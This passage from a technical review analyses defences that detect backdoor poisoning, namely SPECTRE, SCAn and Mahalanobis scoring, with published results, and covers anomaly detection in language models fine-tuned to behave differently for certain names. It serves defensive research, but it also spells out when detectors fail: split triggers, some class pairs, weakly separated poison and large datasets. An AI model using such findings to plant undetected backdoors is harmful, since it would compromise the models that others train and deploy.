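| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Scoring by squared length failed to remove more than a third of the poison in the three-pixel attack, and scoring by projection failed to remove nearly a quarter in the one-pixel attack. Quantum entropy scoring with β = 4 was best or tied for best on all three attacks.

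Projection failed on the one-pixel attack and did well on the three-pixel attack, even though a single trigger should suit it because it creates one spike in the simplest model. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to how the poisoned examples were spread. In the large one-pixel attack, the whitened poison had high variance in many directions. In the small three-pixel attack, it had high variance in only one, and squared length diluted the signal by also counting directions in which the whitened clean data dominated.

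The earlier formula for a poisoned group with its own covariance Σₚ accounts for the first case. After whitening, the data's covariance includes both a term πΣₚ and the spike along the mean shift. If the poisoned examples are very spread out, the πΣₚ term tilts the top eigenvector away from the shift. Hayase and colleagues measured an angle of 35.7° between the top eigenvector and the shift, and concluded that the eigenvector did not separate the groups.

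The angle alone seems too small to explain the failure, since projection would preserve 81% of the distance between the means (cos 35.7° ≈ 0.81). The spread probably matters in a second way, because if the poisoned examples vary widely along the top eigenvector, some land near the clean mean and get low scores. Squared length can still catch these examples because they lie far out in other directions.

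There is little theory on how to choose β. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), another version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, uses SPECTRE's normalization and derives a formula for the cut-off between removed and retained examples. With unlimited data, perfect estimates and a poison share of 0.024, the formula puts the cut-off between about 2.1 and 2.5 clean standard deviations from the mean. But these bounds are for a squared projection on one direction, so they don't explain why intermediate values of β did better in the experiments.

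The evidence for β = 4 specifically is also modest. Hayase and colleagues trained one model for each poisoned dataset, and their full results list 13 remaining poisons for what appears to be the same two-pixel attack, compared with 30 here, so differences of this size between neighbouring values of β could be due to chance. The two simple scores failed by much larger margins, and β = 2 and β = 8 also avoided the worst of those failures, so the exact value probably matters less than staying away from both extremes.

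## The SPECTRE procedure and its published results

In SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues combine robust covariance estimation, whitening and QUE scoring. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including the poison.
2. Extract every example's representation at one late layer.
3. For the suspected target label, project the representations onto their top k principal directions.
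4. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean majority in those k dimensions with the robust filter.
5. Whiten all the examples with that label, using the estimate.
6. Give each example a QUE score, with β = 4.
7. Remove the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores.
8. Retrain the network from a fresh start on what remains.

Here n is the number of clean examples with the target label, so εn is the number of poisons.

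### What each step relies on

Steps 1 and 2 assume that the network has learned the trigger and that the chosen layer still separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Hayase and colleagues use the second-to-last residual block. Tran and colleagues used the same block and found that their own method removed the most poison there on average. The block has 64 filters on an 8 × 8 grid, which gives the 4,096 dimensions.

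SPECTRE doesn't find the poisoned examples if the network has barely learned the trigger. In every attack with only 15 poisoned examples, it removed none of them. This did no harm in those tests, because each attack succeeded on less than 2% of test images.

Step 3 makes the robust estimate feasible, but it assumes that the poison's direction lies mostly within the top k directions. In the power-law example with clean variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, poison along the 60th direction has to triple the variance there to be included when k = 20. This requires D ≈ 9.2 with 125 poisons and D ≈ 18 with 31. With k = 100, the direction is included at any D. A small k is therefore most dangerous when there are few poisons.

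Hayase and colleagues tried replacing ordinary PCA in this step with a robust version, and projecting each half of the data onto directions computed from the other half. Neither change improved the results.

Step 4 assumes that the clean data are roughly Gaussian in the k directions kept. A large k makes this less likely because it includes low-variance directions in which some clean examples take extreme values. The filter then discards the wrong examples. Steps 5 and 6 amplify these errors, since whitening turns them into false spikes and QUE scoring gives those spikes extra weight.

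Step 7 assumes that the defender knows ε, and step 8 assumes that the few remaining poisoned examples can't reinstall the backdoor. The number needed to reinstall it depends on the trigger. In undefended networks, the attack succeeded 7.5% of the time with 31 training images containing a single coloured pixel, and 32% of the time with 31 images containing a faint wave pattern.

### Choosing k

No single k works for every attack. In one attack with 500 poisons, SPECTRE removed nearly all of them with k up to about 55 and failed with larger values. In another, which divided 31 poisons between two pixels, k had to be at least 85. (The second attack was harmless, with a success rate of 0.2% when undefended, so it shows how the method behaves more than it shows a danger.)

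The defender can't see how much poison each k removes, so Hayase and colleagues use the mean QUE score as a substitute. For each candidate k, they run steps 3 to 7 and compute the covariance of the remaining examples. They then use this covariance to whiten all the examples, including the removed ones, and compute the mean QUE score. They choose the k with the highest mean.

This works because whitening with a covariance that contains the poison hides it. With 125 poisons at D = 10 and k = 20, and ignoring sampling noise, if the removal step eliminates all the poisons, the remaining examples have the clean covariance, whitening produces a spike of 3.4, and the mean score is about 2.8. If it eliminates half of them, the spike shrinks to about 1.5 and the mean score to 1.4. If it eliminates none, the mean score is close to 1.

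Removing clean examples also raises the score slightly. Suppose a Gaussian class contains no poison and the defender removes the 187 examples furthest out along one direction. The remaining examples have a variance of only 0.80 in that direction, so after whitening the full class has variance 1.25 there. At k = 20 the mean score would be about 1.18. The plotted mean scores for the two-pixel attack with 31 poisons lie between roughly 1.2 and 1.6, so a weak attack scores only slightly higher than a clean class.

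The comparison also favours small k, because a single spike gets about half as much weight in 100 dimensions as in 20. If 20 dimensions capture enough of the poison's shift to give q = 1, 100 dimensions must capture enough to give q ≈ 2.1 to reach the same mean score. The rule could therefore give a k that misses part of the signal.

In the published test, the rule came close to the best possible choice:

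| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for every attack | 76.5% | 0% |
| 100 for every attack | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest mean QUE score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k in hindsight | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The averages understate the difference because a defender faces one attack, and the attacker can look for the worst case. The table covers an unspecified set of attacks, which can't include all those in the appendix. SPECTRE sometimes removed no poison there, so 87.1% isn't a lower bound for the method.

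Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SPECTRE, later described the projection as a way to save computation that matters less to the filter's performance. They fixed k at 32. A fixed k may be safer for the client averages their filter used, but the table shows that for individual images, whether the defence works can depend on k.

### Finding the target label

To find the target label, Hayase and colleagues repeat the search over k for every label and choose the one with the highest mean score. This identified the right label in every attack that had succeeded on more than a third of test images. The search is computationally demanding because, with ten labels and up to 100 values of k, the algorithm as written requires about 1,000 robust estimates.

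The rule always selects exactly one label. It has no minimum score for reporting an attack, so it would remove examples even from a clean dataset. If an attacker targeted two labels, it would treat only one. A natural group of clean examples could also make it select the wrong label. The 125 deer photographed in snow from the earlier example would raise the mean score as much as a backdoor at D = 10, so if the real poison were weaker and in another class, SPECTRE would remove examples from the deer class instead.

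Wang and colleagues use a more cautious rule. For each label, they divide the average score of the examples above the removal cut-off by the average score of those below it, and they keep the 20% of labels with the highest ratios. In tests on handwritten characters with 30% of clients malicious, the labels they kept always included the true target if the defender could rule out at least one of the ten labels in advance, but sometimes did not include it otherwise.

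### Results with trucks labelled as deer

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-32, a 32-layer residual network. The attacker planted between 15 and 500 poisoned images among the 5,000 clean pictures of deer. Hayase and colleagues trained one network on each poisoned dataset. For the pixel and periodic attacks, they also retrained one network after each defence.

The SPECTRE paper compares its method with the PCA defence and with a clustering defence, which divides the representations into two groups and treats one as suspicious. Every method removed 1.5εn examples. The clustering defence was also given an oracle that identified the group with the larger share of poison.

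In another respect, the comparison put clustering at a disadvantage. The original method can discard a whole group, but here the defence removed random members of the suspicious group until it reached the removal limit. If a group contained 500 poisons and 1,000 clean images, the defence would remove only about half of the poisons.

The poisoned images in the pixel attacks were trucks. When an attack used two or three pixels, each poisoned example carried only one of them, which weakened its signal in the representations. The periodic attacks used a faint wave pattern instead of a pixel, or two patterns in the same way. The table gives the attack's success rate without a defence and after each defence, for a selection of these attacks:

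| Trigger | Poisons | No defence | PCA | Clustering | SPECTRE | Poisons SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 62% | 35% | 55% | 0% | 122 |
| One wave | 500 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 0.4% | 493 |
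| One wave | 125 | 91% | 92% | 89% | 0% | 123 |
| Two waves | 125 | 88% | 87% | 83% | 0% | 124 |

SPECTRE was about equally effective against the attacks that the table leaves out. In all the pixel and periodic attacks with at least 62 poisons, it removed at least about 92% of the poisons, and the attack success rate after retraining was never above 0.4%. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%.

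In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisons, the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after the PCA defence, which Hayase and colleagues attribute to the defence removing only clean images. But removing about 187 clean images raised the poison share only from 2.44% to 2.53%, which seems too little to explain the rise. In the three-pixel attack with 125 poisons, the PCA defence again removed only clean images, yet the success rate fell from 62% to 35%. Retraining a network from a new random start evidently changes a weak attack's success rate by tens of percentage points.

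With one run per setting, we can't separate any effect of the PCA defence from this variation. The number of poisons removed is more reliable evidence, and it clearly shows that the PCA defence failed. The variation matters much less for SPECTRE's results, since the attack's success rate was close to zero after nearly every run.

The third family consists of label-consistent attacks, in which the poisoned images are real deer with correct labels. The attacker alters them so that they are hard to recognize as deer and adds a small patch to each corner, so the network learns to rely on the patch. Hayase and colleagues tested three ways of altering the images, two with small adversarial perturbations and one with a generative network. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all three cases when there were at least 62. These tests did not include retraining, but once every poisoned image is removed,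 a retrained network has none from which to learn the backdoor.

The PCA defence either worked or failed completely on the two perturbation attacks. In one of them, it removed all the poisons when there were 250 but only 1 when there were 125, although the attack with 125 still succeeded on 84% of test images. A spectral threshold would produce a jump like this, because halving the number of poisons can drop the spike below the largest clean variance. The attack can remain almost as effective because its success doesn't depend on how the spike compares with the clean variances.

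### The contribution of robust whitening

Hayase and colleagues tested which steps matter by running SPECTRE without whitening and then with whitening by the ordinary sample covariance. In the one-pixel attack with 250 poisons, SPECTRE removed 131 poisons without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with its standard robust whitening.

They tested 18 attacks, six in each family. Adding up the poisons gives these shares:

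| Family | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 43% | 70% | 99% |
| Periodic | 28% | 64% | 99% |
| Label-consistent | 90% | 99% | 100% |

The counts for full SPECTRE differ slightly from those in the main results. For example, it removed 124 of the 125 one-pixel poisons here, compared with 122 in the main results. These differences are far smaller than the gaps between the columns.

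The middle column reflects the failure of self-whitening, which leaves no direction for QUE scoring to weight more heavily than the others. If the mean and covariance both come from the whole class, the exponent in SPECTRE's score becomes zero divided by zero. If the covariance is divided by n − 1, as is common, every direction instead gets equal weight and the score reduces to squared length.

The weak signal in length explains how this version could still remove 203 of the 250 poisons. If the poisoned and clean groups have the same covariance, the average excess in squared length is at most about 20 with 250 poisons. This excess is more than three standard deviations of the clean squared lengths in 20 dimensions, but only about 1.4 standard deviations in 100 dimensions.

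This limit doesn't explain the whole pattern. The limit is 10 for 500 poisons and 40 for 125, so ordinary whitening should find the smaller group more easily if both lie far from the clean data. But in the one-pixel attacks it removed 471 of 500 poisons and only 51 of 125. The network probably reacted less strongly to the trigger when it had seen fewer examples, as the attack's lower success rate suggests. The wide variation among the 500 poisons also adds to the length of their whitened representations, even though self-whitening limits the distance between the means.

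The label-consistent attacks fit the simple calculation better. In one of them, ordinary whitening removed all 125 poisons, while the version without whitening removed only 1. But in two attacks with more poison, ordinary whitening did slightly worse than no whitening. The larger loss was in the two-wave attack with 500 poisons, where whitening reduced the number removed from 457 to 407. When the poison already dominates the raw spectrum, self-whitening mainly shrinks a signal the defender could have used.

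Wang and colleagues give an example where both alternatives, no whitening and self-whitening, fail completely. All the poisons sit at a single point, along a direction with very little clean variance. Without whitening, the top eigenvector is nearly perpendicular to that direction, so the poisons project close to the centre and get low scores. With self-whitening, PCA picks a random direction, which in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the poison direction. In either case the defender removes clean examples and the poison share rises. Their argument predicts a more complete failure than most of the ablation shows, because it uses projection onto a single eigenvector and ignores length in all other directions.

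### Failures on other pairs of classes

The published abstract states that SPECTRE can "completely remove backdoors whenever the benchmark backdoor attacks are successful". This describes the experiments with trucks and deer well, but some results in the appendix contradict it. The appendix reports pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes, with 125 or 500 poisoned examples and one or three pixels.

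With a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 118 poisons when there were 125, and at least 493 when there were 500, across all nine pairs. The highest remaining attack success rate was 7.5%, for dogs labelled as cats, and much of this is probably ordinary confusion between the two animals. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that a network trained on correct labels already classified 6.1% of dogs with their trigger as cats.

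The three-pixel attacks were harder. In six of the 18, success after retraining was still above 10%:

| Source and target | Poisons | Removed by SPECTRE | Success, no defence | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane as truck | 500 | 374 | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| Dog as cat | 500 | 400 | 99.8% | 14.6% |
| Bird as dog | 125 | 27 | 59.8% | 19.6% |
| Deer as automobile | 125 | 0 | 53.6% | 34.6% |
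| Dog as cat | 125 | 1 | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Frog as bird | 125 | 0 | 20.8% | 21.1% |

The undefended figure for birds labelled as dogs may be wrong. In all four attacks, the appendix gives the same undefended rates for this pair as for automobiles labelled as horses, which looks like a copying error.

In the smaller attack on dogs and cats, SPECTRE removed 1 poison and about 186 clean images, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.53 to 0.67. Retraining alone could again produce a rise of this size. The clustering defence removed 2 poisons, and the success rate afterwards was 0.66.

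Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations at an earlier layer, making them hard to tell apart at the second-to-last block. If so, D is small at that block, and even whitening with the true clean covariance would not help, so a defender would have to look at an earlier layer. They leave this question to further research and do not test it.

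When the poisons were deer images with one altered pixel and the label "automobile", SPECTRE removed all 125. It removed none in the three-pixel attack, which used the same clean automobile images. Irregularities in the clean data are therefore unlikely to fully explain that failure, although the network was retrained and its representations of those images may differ.

The trigger was weaker in the three-pixel attack. In the one-pixel attack, the pixel worked on 95% of test images. In the three-pixel attack, a single pixel worked on only 16%, and all three together worked on 54%. Each poisoned training example contains only one of the three pixels, so the signal in its representation may be weak even though the combined trigger works at test time. Dividing the poison among three perpendicular shifts also cuts each whitened spike to a third and raises the D needed for detection by a factor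 of about 1.7.

A weak single-pixel trigger doesn't always defeat SPECTRE, however. When horses were labeled "airplane", a one-pixel trigger worked on 18% of test images, and SPECTRE still removed 108 of 125 poisons. The pair of classes also matters, possibly because of the merging that Hayase and colleagues suspect, a poor choice of k, or an inaccurate covariance estimate. One could separate these explanations by whitening with the true clean covariance, which is available in an experiment, and measuring D at several layers.

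The number of poisons left behind is also a poor predictor of how often the attack succeeds. With 500 airplanes labelled as trucks, SPECTRE missed 126, and the attack still succeeded on 58% of test images. When the 500 poisons were frogs labelled as birds, it missed 200, but the success rate fell to 5%.

Despite these failures, SPECTRE did better than the PCA defence. Of the 36 attacks on the nine pairs, 6 kept a success rate above 10% against SPECTRE, compared with 32 against the PCA defence. But the failures show that SPECTRE's near-perfect results for trucks and deer depend partly on that pair of classes, and that an attacker who can try several pairs and divide the trigger has a reasonable chance of getting past SPECTRE.

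### Knowing the number of poisons

SPECTRE uses ε both in the robust filter and to decide how many examples to remove. The search for k and the target label runs the whole detector repeatedly, so ε affects those choices too. In their experiments, Hayase and colleagues set ε to its true value. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that SPECTRE and the PCA defence both assume that at least an upper bound on the share of poison is known.

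SPECTRE's results are not very sensitive to the final cut-off. Hayase and colleagues varied the number of examples removed in three pixel attacks. Removing more examples than there were poisons made little difference, so nearly all the poisons that SPECTRE could find were already at the top of the ranking. This result covers only step 7, and only attacks in which the scores worked well. It doesn't show what happens when the filter and the choice of k use a wrong ε.

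Underestimating the number of poisons is more dangerous than overestimating it. A defender who expects 40 poisons when there are 125 will remove 60 examples and leave at least 65 poisons. In the undefended one-wave attack, 62 poisons achieved a 74% success rate.

SPECTRE removes more clean examples when the defender's guess for ε is too high. Even with the correct ε and 500 poisons, it removes 750 examples, at least 250 of them clean, or 5% of the clean deer. If the defender assumes 500 poisons when there are 125, at least 625 of the 750 removed examples are clean. The PCA defence in its original form discards far more, removing 750 examples from each of the ten labels.

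The clean examples with the highest scores are likely to be unusual, and their loss may not be visible in overall accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 deer among its 10,000 test images. If the network stopped recognizing a rare kind of deer that made up 5% of those 1,000, overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point, which is within the range that Hayase and colleagues report.

The number of clean examples removed rises sharply if the defender doesn't trust the choice of label. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) gave SPECTRE the true number of poisons but let it remove examples from the half of the labels with the highest QUE scores. Dey and Islam removed the same proportion of examples from every class when they tested SPECTRE against an attack that changes only labels. In their test on trucks and deer, SPECTRE had to remove 20% of the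 training set, including 8,555 clean images, to catch 90% of the poisons.

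## Other whitening-based detectors and independent tests

SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance from the class that may contain poisoned examples. Several other detectors also rescale by a clean covariance, but they estimate it from safer data, such as other classes or trusted examples.

### A covariance shared between classes

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, introduced a detector called SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer). It treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which all examples of a class share, and a variation, such as lighting or pose. It assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every clean class, so that one covariance Σ serves for all of them. SCAn estimates Σ from a small clean set and then looks for two groups within each class:

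1. Assign the examples to two groups at random.
2. Estimate the group means μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Compute v = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), the direction that best separates two Gaussian groups with covariance Σ. Reassign each example according to its side of the midpoint between the means along v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
5. Add up how much closer the examples lie to their own group's mean than to the class mean, in squared Mahalanobis distance. Call the total J.

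SCAn flags a class when its J is far from the median J of all classes. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) identifies SCAn's underlying model as linear discriminant analysis, in which the clean and poisoned groups have different means but the same covariance.

If the two groups are exactly the clean and poisoned examples, J equals nπ(1−π)D², or n times the whitened spike strength q. Cutting a Gaussian cloud in half along any direction gives a J of about 0.64n, so a clean class also has a large J, and J must be compared between classes. When q is below roughly 0.64, cutting the clean examples in half explains more variation than separating out the poison does, and the groups that SCAn finds no longer match the clean and poisoned examples.

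Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 1,376 networks trained on traffic signs and 320 trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 clean images to estimate the covariance. Against ordinary triggers, a threshold that caught 99.5% of infected classes flagged no clean ones. SCAn can also check inputs one at a time, but it only becomes reliable after about 50 triggered images. In this mode, a threshold that caught 99.5% of triggered inputs also flagged 0.74% of clean traffic signs and 0.34% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

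In a further test, SCAn still found the infected class when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class carried the trigger.

Sharing a covariance across classes could help even a defender with no clean data. Suppose one of ten equally large classes contains poison and the defender averages all ten covariances. Only a tenth of the poison's variance remains in the average. By the earlier formula for a partly cleaned covariance, whitening with this average would leave a spike strength of 1.7 for poison at D = 10, compared with 2.4 for a perfect estimate.

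This depends on the classes having similar covariances. If deer pictures had three times the average variance in some direction, whitening would leave a variance of 3 there, the same as 125 poisons would produce at D ≈ 9. Tang and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for faces and traffic signs. It is less obviously reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose classes include both animals and vehicles, although SCAn worked there too.

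An attacker can weaken SCAn's comparison by poisoning many classes. With 1% of the training set as clean data, SCAn began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. On traffic signs, SCAn handled 21 targets among 43 classes with a clean set of 18%.

### Mahalanobis distance on activations

A simpler detector fits a mean and covariance to trusted examples and scores every other example by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean. The squared distance is the squared length after whitening, which equals the QUE score at β = 0 up to a constant. *DUP* (2025) applies this method to language models. It sums the distances from a clean centroid over the layers where they are most informative and combines the total with a spectral signature score.

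The method scores each example separately, so the share of poisoned examples doesn't affect the scores. The number of dimensions does affect them, as it does any score based on length. At D = 10, the average poisoned example scores seven clean standard deviations above the clean average in 100 dimensions, but only 1.1 above it in 4,096 dimensions.

### Quirky language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same scores to the broader problem of noticing when a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, without knowing beforehand what the anomaly will look like. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this on "quirky" language models, which they fine-tuned to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named Bob. The detector gets trusted examples of easy questions with Alice in the prompt, and must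 then tell Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions.

The detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on each layer's activations. It fits a Gaussian to their outputs and scores examples by Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that the detector's average AUROC is 0.95, where AUROC is the probability of ranking an anomalous example above a normal one.

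A detector could get this result from the name in the prompt alone, so Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each character, with no overlap between the trusted and test data. They computed the covariance from the trusted activations and, for QUE scoring, used it to whiten a whole batch of test examples.

The average AUROC across tasks was:

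| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| QUE | 0.936 | 0.791 |

EleutherAI's earlier report gives 0.871 for what appears to be the same Mahalanobis test on Mistral, so small differences in this table may not mean much.

QUE scoring had an advantage here that it would not have in detecting poison. As Johnston and colleagues note, SPECTRE assumes that anomalies are rare and that no trusted data exist, but in their experiments anomalies are common and trusted data are available. If half of the test examples are anomalous, π(1−π) is 0.25, about ten times its value in the running example, so the same D produces a spike about ten times as strong.

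The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, most detectors did well with both models. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC across all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* attributes much of the difference to the distance between group means. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the Alice and Bob means by the total variance of the activations. They found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

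A rough calculation gives similar values. Both models have 4,096 dimensions per layer. If the variance were equal in every dimension and the two groups were the same size, a ratio of 0.01 would correspond to D ≈ 6.4 and a ratio of 0.1 to D ≈ 20. Mahalanobis distance with a perfect covariance would then have an AUROC of about 0.62 at the lower ratio and 0.999 at the higher one.

Real activations have uneven variance, so the ratio is only a rough substitute for D. A shift along low-variance directions can give a large D with a small ratio. This might explain why detection worked at three layers of Mistral despite a low ratio, although EleutherAI did not test this.

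Replacing Mahalanobis distance with another score seldom helped. Across tasks and layers, its results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a method based on nearby examples, and 0.99 with those of a count of newly active features in a sparse autoencoder. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

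Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the model's losses instead of its representations. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record each example's loss after each change. Losses on normal examples tend to rise and fall with those on trusted examples, while losses on anomalous examples do so less. The paper reports an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several types of language-model backdoor, including cases where detectors based on representations failed. Like the Mahalanobis detectors, the method requires a trusted set.

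### Reading more singular vectors without whitening

A defender with no estimate of the clean covariance can still use more than the top singular vector. Studies of code models commonly use ten. Le and colleagues tried 1 to 50, and also varied the share of data removed and the model that supplied the representations.

Where the usual settings were not the best, the best settings lowered the attack's success rate after retraining by an average of 42 percentage points. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, the rate fell from 100% to 4%. These drops can't be attributed to the number of vectors alone, because the other settings changed as well.

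Le and colleagues found no setting that was best everywhere, but the best settings followed different patterns at low and high poison rates. The theory gives a reason to expect this difference, since a smaller poison share lowers the spike, so its eigenvector ranks further down and a detector needs more vectors to include it.

A detection score can include the poison's eigenvector and still separate poisoned examples poorly. In the power-law example, with 125 poisoned examples along the 60th clean direction at D = 14.1, the poison's eigenvector ranks 11th. The sum of squared projections on the first 20 eigenvectors includes nearly all of the poison's shift. But clean variation along the first few directions dominates the sum, so the poisoned examples average only about 1.8 clean standard deviations above the clean ones. After whitening the first 100 directions, projection on the top eigenvector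 separates the groups by about 14 clean standard deviations.

A very large poison share causes a different failure. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, applied the unwhitened method with one vector to CIFAR-10. The poison share in the second column follows from the 5,000 clean images per label:

| Training set poisoned | Share of the target label | AUROC | Attack success |
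|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 97% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 97% |

The spike is strongest when half of the examples are poisoned, but detection is close to chance because the common mean then lies halfway between the two groups, giving clean and poisoned examples similar squared projections. Whitening alone would not correct this. A robust estimate of the clean mean would, but it requires a clean majority.

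### Independent tests of SPECTRE

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisons, which is more information than a defender would have. They tested twelve attacks in total, using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Most attacks poisoned 1% or 5% of the training set, and every attack in the main comparison succeeded on more than 80% of test images.

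Their own detector, SCR, caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average in each collection and flagged fewer than 2% of clean images. SPECTRE, SCAn and the six other methods they compared all had lower average detection rates.

SCR uses 30 clean images per class. It approximates each suspicious representation by the closest weighted average of clean ones from the same class and subtracts that average. It then looks for a shift shared by many of the remainders and scores each example along it. SCR therefore removes clean variation by subtraction instead of rescaling.

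The comparison put SPECTRE at a greater disadvantage than the extra information suggests. CIFAR-100 has 500 clean images per label. An attack that relabels 1% of its 50,000 training images adds 500 poisons to the target label, so half the images with that label are poisoned. At 5%, five sixths are. Without a clean majority, a robust estimator could easily treat the poison as normal. SCR avoids this problem because it uses reference images known to be clean.

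SCAn also had little data for estimating its covariance. If it had 30 clean images for each of ten classes, they would provide at most 290 independent deviations from the class means. Without regularization, the defender couldn't invert a covariance estimated from them in more than 290 dimensions.

Dey and Islam tested SPECTRE without giving it the target class. To catch 90% of the poisoned images, it had to flag about 18% of the clean ones.

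In federated experiments by Wang and colleagues, SPECTRE delayed the backdoor for longer than the other existing defences they compared, but didn't prevent it. Some of the team also worked on SPECTRE, so this isn't independent evidence.

Other papers provide less direct evidence. Johnston and colleagues tested the QUE scores with a trusted covariance, so their test did not cover SPECTRE's robust estimation. Tamang did not run SPECTRE but cites it as a stronger method than the one he used.

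### The separation that these methods need

All the detectors that use representations here rely on a difference between the poisoned and clean means:

| Detector | Source of the clean covariance | Signal from the poison |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | Robust estimate from the suspicious class | Whitened spike, π(1−π)D² |
| SCAn | Clean set, pooled across classes | Class total, nπ(1−π)D² |
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted examples | D² added to each squared length |
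| QUE with trusted data | Trusted examples | Whitened spike, π(1−π)D² |
| Several singular vectors | None | Raw spike, π(1−π)‖Δ‖² |

The difference usually has to be several clean standard deviations. In the running example, D had to be about 2.4 in 100 dimensions and 6.1 in 4,096 for the whitened spike. With Mahalanobis distance, D must be about 6.5 in 100 dimensions and 16.5 in 4,096 for the average poisoned example to lie three standard deviations above the clean average.

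Studies have produced poison for which this separation is weak. Tang and colleagues tested such poison on traffic signs and found that a clustering detector set to catch 95% of infected classes also flagged 77.5% of clean ones, though it flagged no clean classes when the poison was ordinary. SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean classes when tested on the weakly separated poison.

SCAn probably succeeded in that test partly because there was so much poison. The attacker planted 800 poisoned images in a training set of about 40,000 images and 43 classes, so poison would make up nearly half of a target class of average size. At that share, D = 3 produces a spike strength of 2.2. With 125 poisons among 5,000 clean examples, the same spike strength would require D ≈ 9.7. The result is weak evidence that SCAn would find a small amount of such poison.

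### A fixed number of poisons in a growing dataset

Suppose that an attacker plants m poisons and the number of clean examples grows. With n examples in total, the poison share is m/n, and for small shares the whitened spike strength is about mD²/n. The threshold √y equals √(k/n). Both fall as n grows, but the spike strength falls in proportion to 1/n and the threshold only to 1/√n. The poison is detectable when

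mD² > √(kn), or D > (kn)^(1/4)/√m.

For a fixed number of poisons, the required D therefore grows as the fourth root of the size of the dataset. The table uses 4,096 dimensions and a perfectly known covariance. All columns except the last are for 125 poisons:

| Clean examples | q at D = 10 | Threshold for q | D required | Poisons required at D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 6.1 | 46 |
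| 50,000 | 0.249 | 0.286 | 10.7 | 144 |
| 500,000 | 0.025 | 0.090 | 19 | 453 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.029 | 34 | 1,431 |

Poison that is easy to detect among 5,000 clean examples falls just below the threshold among 50,000. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions divides the required D by 2.5 in every row, to 2.4 in the first and 13 in the last, provided the reduction keeps the poison's direction. More clean data would also improve an estimate of Σ, but the table assumes that Σ is known exactly.

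This problem is more severe for SCAn. When its groups match the clean and poisoned examples, J is about mD², which doesn't grow with n, but splitting the clean examples in half gives a J of about 0.64n. With m = 125 poisons at D = 10, the correct grouping gives about 12,500. Splitting the clean examples gives only 3,200 when n = 5,000, but 32,000 when n = 50,000, which exceeds the value for the correct grouping.

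The poisons remain just as unusual, but the covariance no longer reveals their direction. Among five million Gaussian examples, the most extreme clean value in a fixed direction is only about five standard deviations from the mean, so poisons at D = 10 would still stand out to anyone who knew which direction to check.

Scoring by length (Mahalanobis distance) avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a direction. In the last row of the table, the top eigenvector carries no information about the poison until D reaches 34, but removing the 188 examples with the greatest Mahalanobis distance would catch about half of the poisons at D ≈ 19. The simpler score can therefore outperform the spectral one in very large datasets.

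These figures hold D fixed. A network may react less strongly to a rarer trigger, which would make the poison harder to detect but might also weaken the attack. Still, an attack can succeed with few poisons. Tang and colleagues cite one that succeeded 86% of the time with 115 poisoned images.

Testing a random part of the data would not help, because it reduces the number of poisons in the same proportion as the clean examples. Testing a random quarter would require a D about 1.4 times as large. Dividing the data by source could help a great deal. If one contributor supplied all 125 poisons along with 5,000 clean examples, testing that contributor's data separately would bring the required D back to 6.1, however large the whole dataset was.
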